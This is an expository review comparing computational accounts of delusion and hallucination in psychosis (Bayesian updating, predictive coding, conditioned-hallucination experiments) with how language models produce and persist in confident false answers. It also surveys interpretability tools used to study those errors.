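# Computational models of delusion and persistent confabulation in language models

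## Delusion, hallucination, confabulation and the errors of language models

Computational psychiatry describes mental illness with mathematical models of how a mind learns and draws conclusions. Several models of psychosis, a state in which a person loses contact with reality, treat delusions and hallucinations as faults in how the mind combines what it expects with what it observes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make outwardly similar errors. They produce false statements fluently and confidently, and sometimes repeat them after a user objects. This similarity raises the question of whether a fault in weighing or checking evidence, like those proposed for psychiatric patients, could also make a language model's false answers persist. Delusions in people who use chatbots are a separate topic.

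### What clinicians mean by the three words

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting ...". *Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) presents and then criticises this definition. The manual's glossary adds that the belief is false, that it rests on incorrect inference about the outside world, and that the person's culture does not ordinarily accept it. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, is slightly less strict, since it allows that contrary experience may shift the belief, though only briefly, in the wording reproduced by CISMeF, a catalogue at Rouen University Hospital.

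Raja, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Dementia*, describe a 92-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in north India carrying flakes of her own skin in a small steel glass. For nearly two years she had felt something crawling under her skin, and she believed the flakes were the cause. She was alert and fully oriented. Her blood tests and skin examination were normal, and a brain scan showed only age-related changes. Reassurance did not change her mind. Antipsychotic medication improved her sleep and eased her distress, but her belief persisted.

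Sullivan-Bissett reports four objections to the DSM definition of delusion. A delusion might happen to be true. It is unclear what would count as proof against some delusions. The exemption for beliefs that a culture shares has no theoretical basis, and it rules out group delusions by definition. Philosophers also dispute whether delusions are beliefs at all, since they don't always guide action the way beliefs do. The first objection matters most for a comparison with machines. If a true belief could be a delusion, it would be one because of how the person formed it and why they keep it, and counting false statements measures neither.

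Hallucinations are perceptual experiences. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) quotes the American Psychiatric Association's definition, which covers experiences that have the clarity and impact of real perception but no outside stimulus to the sense organ. (In an illusion, the person misperceives a real stimulus.) A hallucination need not involve a false belief. *It Is All One-Sided* (Albqaeen, Davies and Shim, 2025) describes a 72-year-old man who lost the sight in his right eye because of a blocked retinal artery. Within six weeks he was seeing small floating shapes and a lizard that moved across his vision, often on blank surfaces or in dim light. He always knew that they were not there. The ICD-11 definition, in CISMeF's *Hallucinations*, covers people with and without such insight.

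Confabulation is making false statements, without intending to deceive, when one lacks the relevant memory or knowledge or does not check it properly. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, whose memory is impaired after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", though it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he falsely says that they are adopted. Clinicians call the original error a primary confabulation and the story that defends it a secondary one.

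Confabulating patients do not fill every gap in their memory, so the usual account of confabulation as gap-filling is incomplete. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015) reviews studies in which these patients answered "I don't know" to questions that hardly anyone could answer, such as who was president of Mexico in 1975. Something besides the missing memory must explain why patients give some invented answers and not others.

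The border between confabulation and delusion is also unclear. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst aneurysm, who was convinced, despite everything around her, that she worked there and repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see patients. In Capgras syndrome, a person believes that an imposter has replaced someone close to them. Sullivan-Bissett treats the syndrome as a standard example of delusion, while *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017) lists it among the confabulations that do not concern memory. Some definitions of confabulation even include resistance to counter-evidence. Bortolotti prefers definitions based on poor grounding, because a confabulated claim can be true by luck.

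### Weighing evidence

Computational accounts of these conditions need a standard of sound reasoning to measure departures from, and the usual standard is Bayes' rule. Suppose a disease affects one person in a hundred, and a test comes back positive for 80% of people who have the disease and 4% of those who do not. The prior is how probable something is before a given piece of evidence arrives: here 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false: here 80 divided by 4, or 20. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

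$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

After a positive result, the odds of having the disease are therefore 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the test and forget how rare the disease is.

On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

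In natural logarithms, the example is −4.60 + 3.00 = −1.60. A second positive result from an independent test of the same quality adds another 3.00 and raises the probability to about 80%. Independence is essential because somebody who heard about a single result twice, and added 3.00 each time, would also arrive at 80% when the evidence supports 17%.

Bayes' rule has a consequence that allows an observer to test a reasoner without knowing the right answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write it as

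$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

where $b$ is the reasoner's belief, expressed as a probability, and $\Delta b$ is the change in it. Whatever the starting belief, the expected change is zero. Statisticians call this the martingale property; *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on the same law, uses its title as the name. A popular short version is that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next update. That is a good rule of thumb, but as *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out, it is wrong in general. The medical test shows why. About 95% of people who take it will get a negative result, so anyone waiting for their result can be fairly sure that their belief in the disease is about to fall. It will fall only slightly, from 1% to 0.2%. The other 5% will see it jump to 17%. Weighted by their probabilities, the small likely fall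 and the large unlikely rise cancel exactly.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, model four errors in updating beliefs: giving too much or too little weight to the prior, and too much or too little to the evidence. They identify overweighting the prior with confirmation bias. Its effect is easy to see in log odds, where each weight multiplies either the prior term or the evidence term. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a false claim and meets evidence that favours the opposite by 20 to 1. A sound reasoner's confidence drops to 83%, but a reasoner who gives the prior double weight becomes 99.8% sure, despite the contrary evidence.

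He et al. use the term "belief entrenchment" for the general tendency to move further towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence. To measure it in language models, they regress the change in a model's expressed confidence on its starting confidence. For a sound reasoner, the slope is zero, and a positive slope means that the starting confidence predicts the change. They use "belief" to mean the confidence that a model's output expresses, and leave aside whether language models have beliefs in the human sense.

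The measure cannot detect a belief that wrongly stays fixed, which matters for any comparison with delusion. A belief that never changes has an expected change of zero, and so passes. Augenblick and Rabin note a related limit of their own statistical test, which can never reject rationality from a single run of very small movements. To detect a reasoner who fails to update, an experimenter has to know how much the evidence should have changed the belief.

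### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. Generating a paragraph takes a few hundred rounds. The pick usually involves some chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a high one it picks improbable tokens more often.

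A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It holds a long list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates these lists, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers a model computes while processing a particular text are its activations, and the numbers that determine how it computes them are its weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text to improve the model's predictions, and in ordinary use they no longer change.

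A language model can draw on stored knowledge, which is what it has learned in its weights, and on context, which is all the text it reads before producing the next token. Context includes the user's question, any documents that come with it, and the model's own earlier output. If a company changed its chief executive last week, the weights hold the old name, and a news report pasted into the prompt supplies the new one. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore such context when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

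To study these conflicts, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) defines a model's stored knowledge on a question as the answer it gives with no context. The experimenter then adds a passage that contradicts this answer, asks again, and records whether the reply matches the first answer, the passage or neither. The definition is convenient but slightly too simple, because a model's weights can hold conflicting information. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes how this leads to different answers when a question is phrased differently, so a single wording might miss some of what the model has stored.

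### Reading and changing what happens inside

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also look at its activations. The main working assumption is that models represent identifiable things as directions in the space of those activations. Such a direction is called a feature. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) finds a large body of evidence for this assumption. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) recounts the classic example from an older and simpler kind of language model, in which subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

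A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on many true and false statements, records the activations, and fits a classifier that tells the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on statements about other subjects, the activations carry information about truth, or about something correlated with it.

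Probes find only what the researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. As *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) sets out, such a program learns to rebuild each activation $h$ as a sum of directions $d_f$ from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $z_f$ is how strongly feature $f$ is active and $b$ is a constant. The researcher must then work out what each direction represents, usually from the texts that activate it. How well these features match human concepts is still an open question.

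Both methods are only observational, so a probe may pick up information in the activations that plays no part in the answer. Steering tests for this by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model is running, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$, and checking whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents such interventions as one of the most direct ways to tell whether a feature influences behaviour or merely accompanies it. The usual concern is that almost any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output, so a convincing experiment compares the chosen direction with random ones of the same size.

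Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher repeats the Italy run but replaces the activations at one layer and one token with those from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the information that determined which city the model named passed through that point. Unlike steering, patching inserts activations that the model itself produced, although in a different run.

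### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

People usually call a language model's confident false statement a "hallucination", but psychiatrists have objected to the term for some years. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued that the word implies perception, and that a text model has no sensory experience to get wrong. They preferred "confabulation", which means a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge and context, though they conceded that fewer people know the word. They also stretched the analogy by likening language models to a left brain hemisphere that lacks the right hemisphere's sense of context and relies on a human supervisor to supply it.

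de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, divide the territory by type of system. For text models they too choose confabulation. For speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turn recorded sound into text, they think hallucination is the closer match, because these systems have an input signal and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke. Whisper is more prone to do so when there is silence or unclear speech, and people who hear voices are likewise more likely to hear words in ambiguous sounds. Hearing loss raises the risk of hallucination too. De Boer and colleagues are careful about how much this proves. They place the similarity in observable behaviour and hold that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different, even where they draw functional parallels such as the one between dopamine and temperature.

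Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, agrees that "hallucination" attributes the error to the wrong faculty, and distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation with clinical use of these systems in mind. If "delusional" keeps its clinical meaning, delusional confabulation is the kind that resists correction. This distinction is more useful here than the choice between "hallucination" and "confabulation" because it directs attention to what happens after the model makes a false statement.

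"Confabulation" also has its critics. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, an article on the medical imaging site AuntMinnie, includes the complaint that the term still makes the machine seem lifelike because its definition mentions intention. A more practical problem is that researchers on language models have given the word incompatible technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps to that usage, but Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations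 Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for answers that stay wrong under every rephrasing. The first definition therefore excludes the stable errors that the second requires. The clinical sense covers both because it doesn't specify how long the false statement lasts, which has to be measured separately.

### Three ways for a false answer to persist

A persistent confabulation is a confident false answer that remains after an attempt to change it. Experimenters try to change the answer in three ways, which test different things.

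Researchers can ask the same question in other words, in a fresh conversation, without supplying new information. An answer that stays the same probably reflects something stable in the weights, but this may only be a falsehood that was common in the training text. De Boer and colleagues would call such a model misinformed and would not count the error as confabulation. The human counterpart is someone who learned a wrong date at school. Because rephrasing adds no evidence, it cannot show how a model responds to evidence.

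Experimenters can add contrary evidence to a model's context, such as a document or an argument. This is the closest to the clinical test for delusion, but also the easiest to misread. A sound reasoner whose confidence fell from 99% to 83% would still give the same answer. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the experimenter has measured confidence before and after adding the evidence and has some idea of how strong the evidence was. A model may also be right to discount a document in its prompt, because the document can be wrong.

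Researchers can also let the conversation continue after a model gives a false answer. That answer is then part of the context for everything that follows, and the model may elaborate on it, much as Henry's claim that he had been married for four months led him to say that his four children were adopted. The natural control is to ask the same question in a fresh conversation. If the model answers correctly there but incorrectly when its earlier mistake is in the context, the weights held the correct answer and the context sustained the error.

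A model can show one kind of persistence without the others. It might give the same false answer to thirty phrasings of a question but drop it after one sentence of correction. Another might answer well in most fresh conversations but, after a single error, defend that error for twenty turns. The psychiatric question of whether a fault in weighing or checking evidence produces the persistence has to be asked separately for each kind. The alternative is that a model that weighed and checked evidence soundly would have behaved the same way if it had started from the same false information.

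## How psychosis may change the balance between expectation and evidence

So far, this report has applied Bayes' rule to claims that are either true or false, such as whether a patient has a disease. Perception also involves estimating quantities, such as how loud a sound is, how long it lasts and where it comes from. Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain might make these estimates by comparing its expectations with sensory input, and it has become one of the main frameworks for computational accounts of psychosis. Researchers have used it to give two seemingly opposite explanations of psychosis. One is that patients give too little weight to their expectations, and the other is that people who hallucinate give them too much.

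### Prediction, error and precision

The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz held that the brain uses learned predictions to work out, unconsciously, what is causing its sensations. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the modern version of this idea as a hierarchy. Suppose someone in a noisy subway station expects a friend to call their name. A high level holds the guess that the friend is calling and sends a prediction down to a level that deals with words. That level predicts speech sounds, and a lower one predicts the frequencies that should reach the ear. Wherever the incoming signal differs from the prediction, the difference travels back up as a prediction error and changes the estimate above. This repeats until the errors stop shrinking. Each level's estimate serves as the prior for the level below it.

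How far an error shifts an estimate depends on precision, the reliability that the brain assigns to the prior and to the evidence. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\pi_p\,\mu_p + \pi_e\,x}{\pi_p + \pi_e} = \mu_p + \frac{\pi_e}{\pi_p + \pi_e}\,(x - \mu_p)$$

Here $\mu_p$ is the value the brain expects, $x$ is the observation, and $\pi_p$ and $\pi_e$ are the precisions of the prior and the evidence. The second form writes the same calculation as an update, in which the brain starts from the expected value and moves towards the observation by a fraction of the distance equal to the evidence's share of the total precision.

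Suppose the prior is 0, the observation is 10 and the evidence has a precision of 4. If the prior has a precision of 1, the brain's estimate moves four fifths of the way to the observation, reaching 8. If the prior has a precision of 16, the estimate moves only one fifth of the way, reaching 2. In each case, the new estimate's precision is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the evidence.

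| Precision of prior | Precision of evidence | Estimate | Precision of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

The last row shows a problem with many of the experiments below. An estimate of 2 can come from a very precise prior or from very imprecise evidence, because only the ratio of the two precisions matters. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* presents both as possible reasons for hearing a voice that isn't there. An experimenter who records only what people report hearing cannot tell the two apart. Asking people how confident they are might help, since the estimate in the second row is sixteen times as precise as the one in the third.

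A precise prior is appropriate when it is reliable. Someone who has lived in a house for thirty years should trust their memory of the staircase over a glimpse of it in the dark. Problems arise when the brain assigns information more or less precision than its reliability warrants. Sterzer and colleagues compare a brain that overrates its sensory evidence to a statistician who mistakes a chance fluctuation for a real effect.

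They also link the theory to brain chemistry, proposing that predictions travel mainly through the NMDA receptor, which responds to the neurotransmitter glutamate, while dopamine and acetylcholine signal precision. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors and can cause psychosis-like symptoms in healthy people, and antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors. Neither fact shows whether expectations in psychosis are too weak or too strong.

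### Noise as news, and expectation as sound

In 2009 Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith proposed that a single disturbance could produce both hallucinations and delusions. *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events* summarizes their proposal as a disturbance in how prediction errors update perceptions and beliefs. In 2013 Rick Adams and colleagues were among those who developed the idea in terms of precision. In what Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical account, priors lose precision, or sensory evidence gains it, and the estimate moves too far towards the evidence. In the table, such a brain would arrive at 8 when the sound answer was 2.

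Sensory signals always contain some noise, and a brain with imprecise priors treats this noise as meaningful. A stranger's glance or a passing car produces a large prediction error and seems to need an explanation. In *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024) connect this with the delusional mood, a state that can precede psychosis, in which ordinary things feel full of hidden meaning. They quote a man who wrote of his own psychosis that this mood "makes one literally question everything". A delusion then explains what the person has been noticing. Imprecise priors might also make it easier for the person to accept a bizarre explanation.

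Several findings support this account. Many visual illusions depend on prior knowledge, and people with psychosis resist some of them better than other people do. Their eyes follow a smoothly moving target less accurately than other people's, but follow it more accurately when it changes its motion unpredictably. General impairment can't easily explain this combination, because it should make patients worse at both tasks. Patients also fail to damp the sensations that their own movements cause. The brain normally predicts these sensations, and someone whose predictions failed might conclude that another person was moving their arm, a well-known delusion of control.

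The same reasoning can apply to hearing voices. If the brain fails to predict its own inner speech, that speech may seem to come from someone else. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* finds some evidence that such failures are linked to more severe hallucinations, but the evidence is far from consistent.

Corlett, Horga and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, argue that hallucinations come from priors that are too precise. The formula covers this case if the numbers are swapped. Suppose someone expects a tone of loudness 10 in a silent room, where the observation is 0. With a prior precision of 16 and an evidence precision of 4, the estimate is 8, and the person hears a tone. With a prior precision of 1 and the same evidence precision, the estimate is only 2. Their evidence is laboratory work in which strong expectations made healthy people hallucinate, and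 in which people who hallucinate in daily life were more susceptible. Fletcher and Philip Corlett co-wrote both reviews, so the two accounts do not come from rival camps.

### Hearing tones that nobody played

Experimenters have known since the 1940s that if they pair a sight with a sound often enough, some people will hear the sound when only the sight appears. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) used this effect to test the strong-prior account in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. Their participants watched for a checkerboard and listened for a faint tone in white noise. At first the tone usually came with the checkerboard, at a volume the participant could just detect. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tone grew fainter and was absent more often, while the checkerboard kept appearing. The researchers counted each report of a tone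 when there was none as a conditioned hallucination.

They recruited four groups to separate the effects of hearing voices from those of being ill. Fifteen people had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but heard none, 15 heard voices every day without any diagnosis, and 15 had neither voices nor a diagnosis. All four groups had conditioned hallucinations, but the two groups who heard voices had more of them and were more confident about them, with or without a diagnosis. They said "yes" more often than the other groups only when the tone was absent or so faint that participants would detect it a quarter of the time.

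Participants might say "yes" without hearing anything, so the researchers scanned their brains during the task. Regions that respond to real tones were more active during conditioned hallucinations than when they correctly reported silence, which suggests that participants heard something. The researchers also fitted a model of learning to each person's answers. One of its parameters, ν, is the weight of the prior relative to the observation, so it plays the same role as the ratio of precisions in the table. A value of 1 gives the two equal weight. People who heard voices had higher values of ν than people who did not, again regardless of diagnosis.

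Participants with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was breaking down. Powers and colleagues suggested that this could reflect either a strong prior that such links stay fixed or a weak prior about how changeable they are. Because the same result fits both descriptions, "strong" and "weak" mean little unless a researcher specifies which prior they describe.

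The study had only 59 participants, but larger ones have followed. *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (2022) reports on 249 people who hallucinated and 209 who did not. Conditioned hallucinations correlated more closely with the recent severity of a person's hallucinations than with their peak frequency. Forty of those who hallucinated repeated the task later, and the weight they gave to priors had changed along with the frequency of their hallucinations. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* cites a further replication in people at high risk of psychosis.

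Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran the task online with 447 people from the general population. Participants more prone to hallucination again reported more tones that were not played and gave more weight to priors, though prior weight was only about an eighth of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation increase in proneness. The researchers also replaced the checkerboard with pictures of spiders or flowers. Their preregistered hypotheses were that threat would either strengthen conditioned hallucinations or weaken them by distracting people, but it did neither overall. Participants who feared spiders seemed to learn the link between picture and tone faster and then give it up faster, the opposite of the rigid belief that some theories predict under threat.

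Cassidy, Balsam and colleagues (2018), in *A Perceptual Inference Mechanism for Hallucinations Linked to Striatal Dopamine*, had unmedicated patients with schizophrenia reproduce the length of tones. Those with more severe hallucinations relied more on the lengths they had come to expect, and this bias was associated with greater dopamine release in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. According to *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases in Human Perceptual Inference of Time Intervals*, the effect was greatest when the tones varied widely, which made expectations least reliable. The fault may therefore lie more in failing to discount unreliable expectations than in relying too heavily on expectations in general.

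### An expectation and its weight

Someone can report too many tones because they strongly expect a tone or because they give an ordinary expectation too much weight. del Rio, Kafadar and colleagues (2024), in *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts differ between those with hallucinations and synesthesia*, gave the tone task to 66 people with synaesthesia, in whom one perception sets off another, so that a letter might always appear red. The researchers expected them to behave like people who hallucinate. Instead, the synaesthetes reported more tones at every volume, including when a tone was really there. In the fitted model they expected the tone more strongly and held on to that expectation for longer, but there was no clear sign that they gave it extra weight. (The statistical evidence on weight was inconclusive, so a small difference could still exist.)

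This distinction is important in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025). Horga had co-written the 2018 review in favour of strong priors. Here he and his colleagues simulated listeners to test whether a strong prior would produce the behaviour that people who hallucinate show. Their example is the listener in the subway station. The simulated listener decides whether it heard its name by adding the log odds of its expectation to the log odds of the evidence, as in the disease example.

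After each trial, the listener is told whether the sound was present and shifts its expectation towards the right answer by a fixed fraction of the error, called the learning rate. Buck and colleagues treated a low learning rate as equivalent to a strong prior, since a slow learner keeps its expectation despite contrary evidence. They then altered the listener in various ways that excess dopamine might plausibly cause. An alteration passed only if it reproduced two findings that many laboratories have reported: people prone to hallucinations more readily say that a sound is present, and they are more confident when they are wrong.

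Slow learning alone reproduced neither finding. The usual experiments play the sound on half the trials, so a listener who starts out expecting it half the time is already accurate and has nothing to correct. Slow learning reproduced the findings only when the listener also started with an expectation above one half, because the listener then kept that bias. With a normal learning rate, the same bias would fade over the experiment, which does not match the human data.

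The result would be much the same if a strong prior meant extra weight instead of slow learning. An even expectation has log odds of zero, so doubling them changes nothing, whereas doubling the log odds of a 70% expectation raises it to 84%. Extra weight therefore produces false perceptions only where the expectation is already biased in the wrong direction. In the checkerboard experiments, training created that bias, so the simulations do not overturn the 2017 result. They show that "too much weight on the prior" is an incomplete explanation of hallucination without an account of where the prior came from. Similarly, if a language model relied too heavily on its stored knowledge, this would cause errors only where that knowledge was wrong.

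Fast learning, which by the same reasoning would correspond to a weak prior, also failed to reproduce the behaviour. It raised confidence in false alarms but did not make the simulated listener more likely to report a sound. The behaviour did appear in a listener that learned more from a sound's presence than from its absence, and in another that learned faster when a sound came with a reward. In these simulations, the behaviour that researchers have taken as the mark of a strong prior therefore has at least three possible causes, and Buck and colleagues found that standard tasks could not reliably distinguish them. When they generated artificial data from known settings, they could recover those settings only poorly. They did not simulate another possible cause, circular inference, which is the proposal that a brain counts the same information more than once.

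No patients took part in these tests. Equating a strong prior with slow learning is also disputable, because Powers and colleagues estimated the prior's weight and the learning rate separately. The next step is an experiment that can distinguish between the remaining explanations, and Buck and colleagues have designed one that independently varies the chance of a sound and the reward for reporting it.

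### Patients who combined sights and sounds normally

If schizophrenia involved a general fault in weighing priors against evidence, the fault should appear in tasks unrelated to voices. Rohe, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, tested for such a fault in 17 people with schizophrenia and 23 without. On each trial, participants saw one to four flashes, heard one to four beeps, and reported how many flashes or how many beeps there had been.

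The task uses a familiar illusion in which people often see two flashes when a single flash comes with two beeps. This happens because hearing is better than sight at separating events in time, so the brain gives it more weight. If the numbers are very different, such as one flash and four beeps, people should conclude that the flashes and beeps have separate sources and give the beeps less weight. Participants therefore needed a prior for how many events to expect and another for how likely it was that the flashes and beeps came from the same source.

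The patients were as accurate as the other participants, the beeps pulled their answers just as far, and they discounted the beeps in the same way when the numbers differed. On these measures the statistics favoured the conclusion that the groups did not differ, which is stronger than failing to find a difference. Rohe and colleagues then compared ten models of how a person might reach an answer. In the model that performed best for both groups, people made one estimate for a shared source and another for separate sources, then averaged them according to how probable each arrangement was. Both groups also revised their expectations in the same way from one trial to the next.

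One result did point towards a strong prior. The patients' expectations about number were somewhat narrower, and so more precise (p = 0.026), but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the eight parameters the researchers compared (p = 0.21). Recordings of electrical brain activity were also similar between groups, except that an early signal about the flashes was less precise in the patients.

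With 17 patients, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The patients were also taking medication, which might have restored the balance, and had few psychotic symptoms at the time. If prior weight rises and falls with hallucinations, as the retests suggested, patients who are hardly hallucinating should look nearly normal, so the result may not conflict with the tone experiments. It still counts against the idea that people with schizophrenia have a permanent fault in how they weigh every kind of evidence. Rohe and colleagues note that earlier studies fairly often linked heavy reliance on priors to symptoms, but that direct comparisons between patients and healthy people had given results in both directions.

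### Levels of the hierarchy and stages of illness

Weak and strong priors may be compatible if they operate at different levels. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that the auditory system may have a strong prior for speech, much as people tend to see faces in clouds, while the predictions that mark a person's inner speech as their own are weak. Noise in the auditory system would then sound like a voice, and the voice would seem to belong to someone else.

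*Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* (Haarsma, Knolle and colleagues, 2020) measured the influence of prior beliefs at two levels, perceptual and cognitive, in the same people. The participants were 30 people in a first episode of psychosis, 29 at clinical risk of one, and 32 healthy controls. They heard mixtures of the syllables "ba" and "da" and judged which was stronger. In the perceptual task, they also watched a face pronounce one of the two. When the face pronounced "ba", the mixture had to contain more "da" before it sounded balanced, and the size of that shift measured the influence of the lips. In the cognitive task, participants instead saw a written syllable before the sound and had already learned which sound tended to follow it.

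People in a first episode of psychosis relied more on the written cue than the at-risk group or the controls did. They also relied more on lip movements than the at-risk group did. The at-risk group relied on lip movements slightly less than the controls, but this difference was only marginal. The findings therefore support strong high-level priors in psychosis, but give only tentative evidence of weak low-level priors, and only in people who had not yet become ill. An earlier study of schizophrenia, which Haarsma and colleagues cite, found evidence against any such difference between levels.

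The source of an expectation may matter as much as its level. In the first experiment of *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) played 92 healthy volunteers distorted words, and word-like sounds that contained no speech, at five levels of clarity. Those who scored higher for hallucination-proneness were more inclined to report a word. They were also worse at telling words from non-words, even in the clearest recordings. Poorer discrimination suggests less precise evidence, so a strong prior need not be the whole explanation, as the last two rows of the table show.

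In the second experiment, 100 people listened to distorted words, with an expectation about each word that came either from their own earlier guess or from the experimenter. Both sources were right half the time. More hallucination-prone people were swayed more by their own guesses when those were wrong, and used the experimenter's suggestions less when those were right. A single parameter for "prior strength" cannot capture this, because one expectation gained influence while the other lost it. Researchers could look for the same pattern in a language model, whose context holds both its own earlier answers and information from the user.

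Another way to reconcile the two faults is to place them at different stages of the illness. *A computational account of the development and evolution of psychotic symptoms* (Powers, Angelos and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the illness begins when underactive NMDA receptors make the cortex overexcitable. The resulting noise produces false prediction errors, and the person starts to form delusional ideas. Over time the brain learns that its senses are unreliable and relies more on its priors. This is a sensible response to noisy evidence, but it makes hallucinations more likely and entrenches the beliefs that the noise had already produced.

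The proposal predicts that people whose senses become less informative for other reasons will rely on priors and hallucinate, but will not become deluded, because they don't have the flood of false errors. This is usually true of people who lose their sight and begin to see things, and it was true of the man who saw a lizard and knew that it wasn't there. The results of Haarsma and colleagues are also consistent with the proposal, since priors were slightly weak in people at risk and strong in people who were ill. But these were different people at different stages. A proper test would follow the same people from before their first symptoms, and nobody has yet traced the whole sequence this way. Critics also worry that a theory with so many levels and stages can fit almost any result.

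### Firmer for hallucinations than for delusions

Experiments with tones and noisy speech provide good evidence that people who hallucinate, or are prone to, rely more on some of their expectations when they perceive sounds. The effect has appeared in several samples, in people with and without a diagnosis, and it changes as their symptoms change. The underlying fault is less certain. It may be extra weight on expectations, a bias formed long before the experiment, or poorer evidence from the senses.

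The evidence on delusions is thinner. In the 2017 experiment, the weight people gave to prior expectations was related to hearing voices but not to having a psychotic illness, even though a psychotic illness without hallucinations usually involves delusions. Batkovskyte and colleagues repeated their first analysis with scores for delusion-proneness and found no significant effect. Sterzer and colleagues cite a study of ambiguous pictures in which people more prone to delusions relied less than others on what they already knew about the details. The strongest result in the other direction comes from Haarsma and colleagues, whose first-episode patients all had current or recent delusions. But the expectation in that task was about which syllable would follow a written cue. Participants had learned it for the experiment and had no reason to care about it, so it was very different from a conviction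 that one's wife is an imposter.

The weak-prior account also struggles to explain why delusions persist, which is their central feature. If contrary evidence drives learning, and patients overreact to evidence, they should abandon a delusion as easily as they adopted it. Some researchers reply that high-level priors become more precise to compensate for noise at lower levels, or that the brain learns more slowly after its predictions have repeatedly failed. Harding and colleagues find these additions unsatisfying because they do not explain the sudden change from searching for an explanation to being certain of one. Some patients describe their delusion as a revelation that arrived complete.

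Harding and colleagues use hybrid predictive coding, which adds a shortcut to the usual cycle of prediction and error. With experience, the brain learns a direct mapping from kinds of input to conclusions, a process called amortised inference. A new input first triggers the conclusion that similar inputs have led to before. The slower cycle then refines this first guess, and the brain uses any difference between the guess and the refined answer to improve the mapping. In a familiar setting, the guess is usually good enough to need no refinement. They illustrate this with a puzzle that asks what *x* is if 2*x* = 20. Nearly everyone answers 10, because they read the line as algebra out of habit, before they reflect on it. Few notice that 0 also works if *x* stands for a missing digit.

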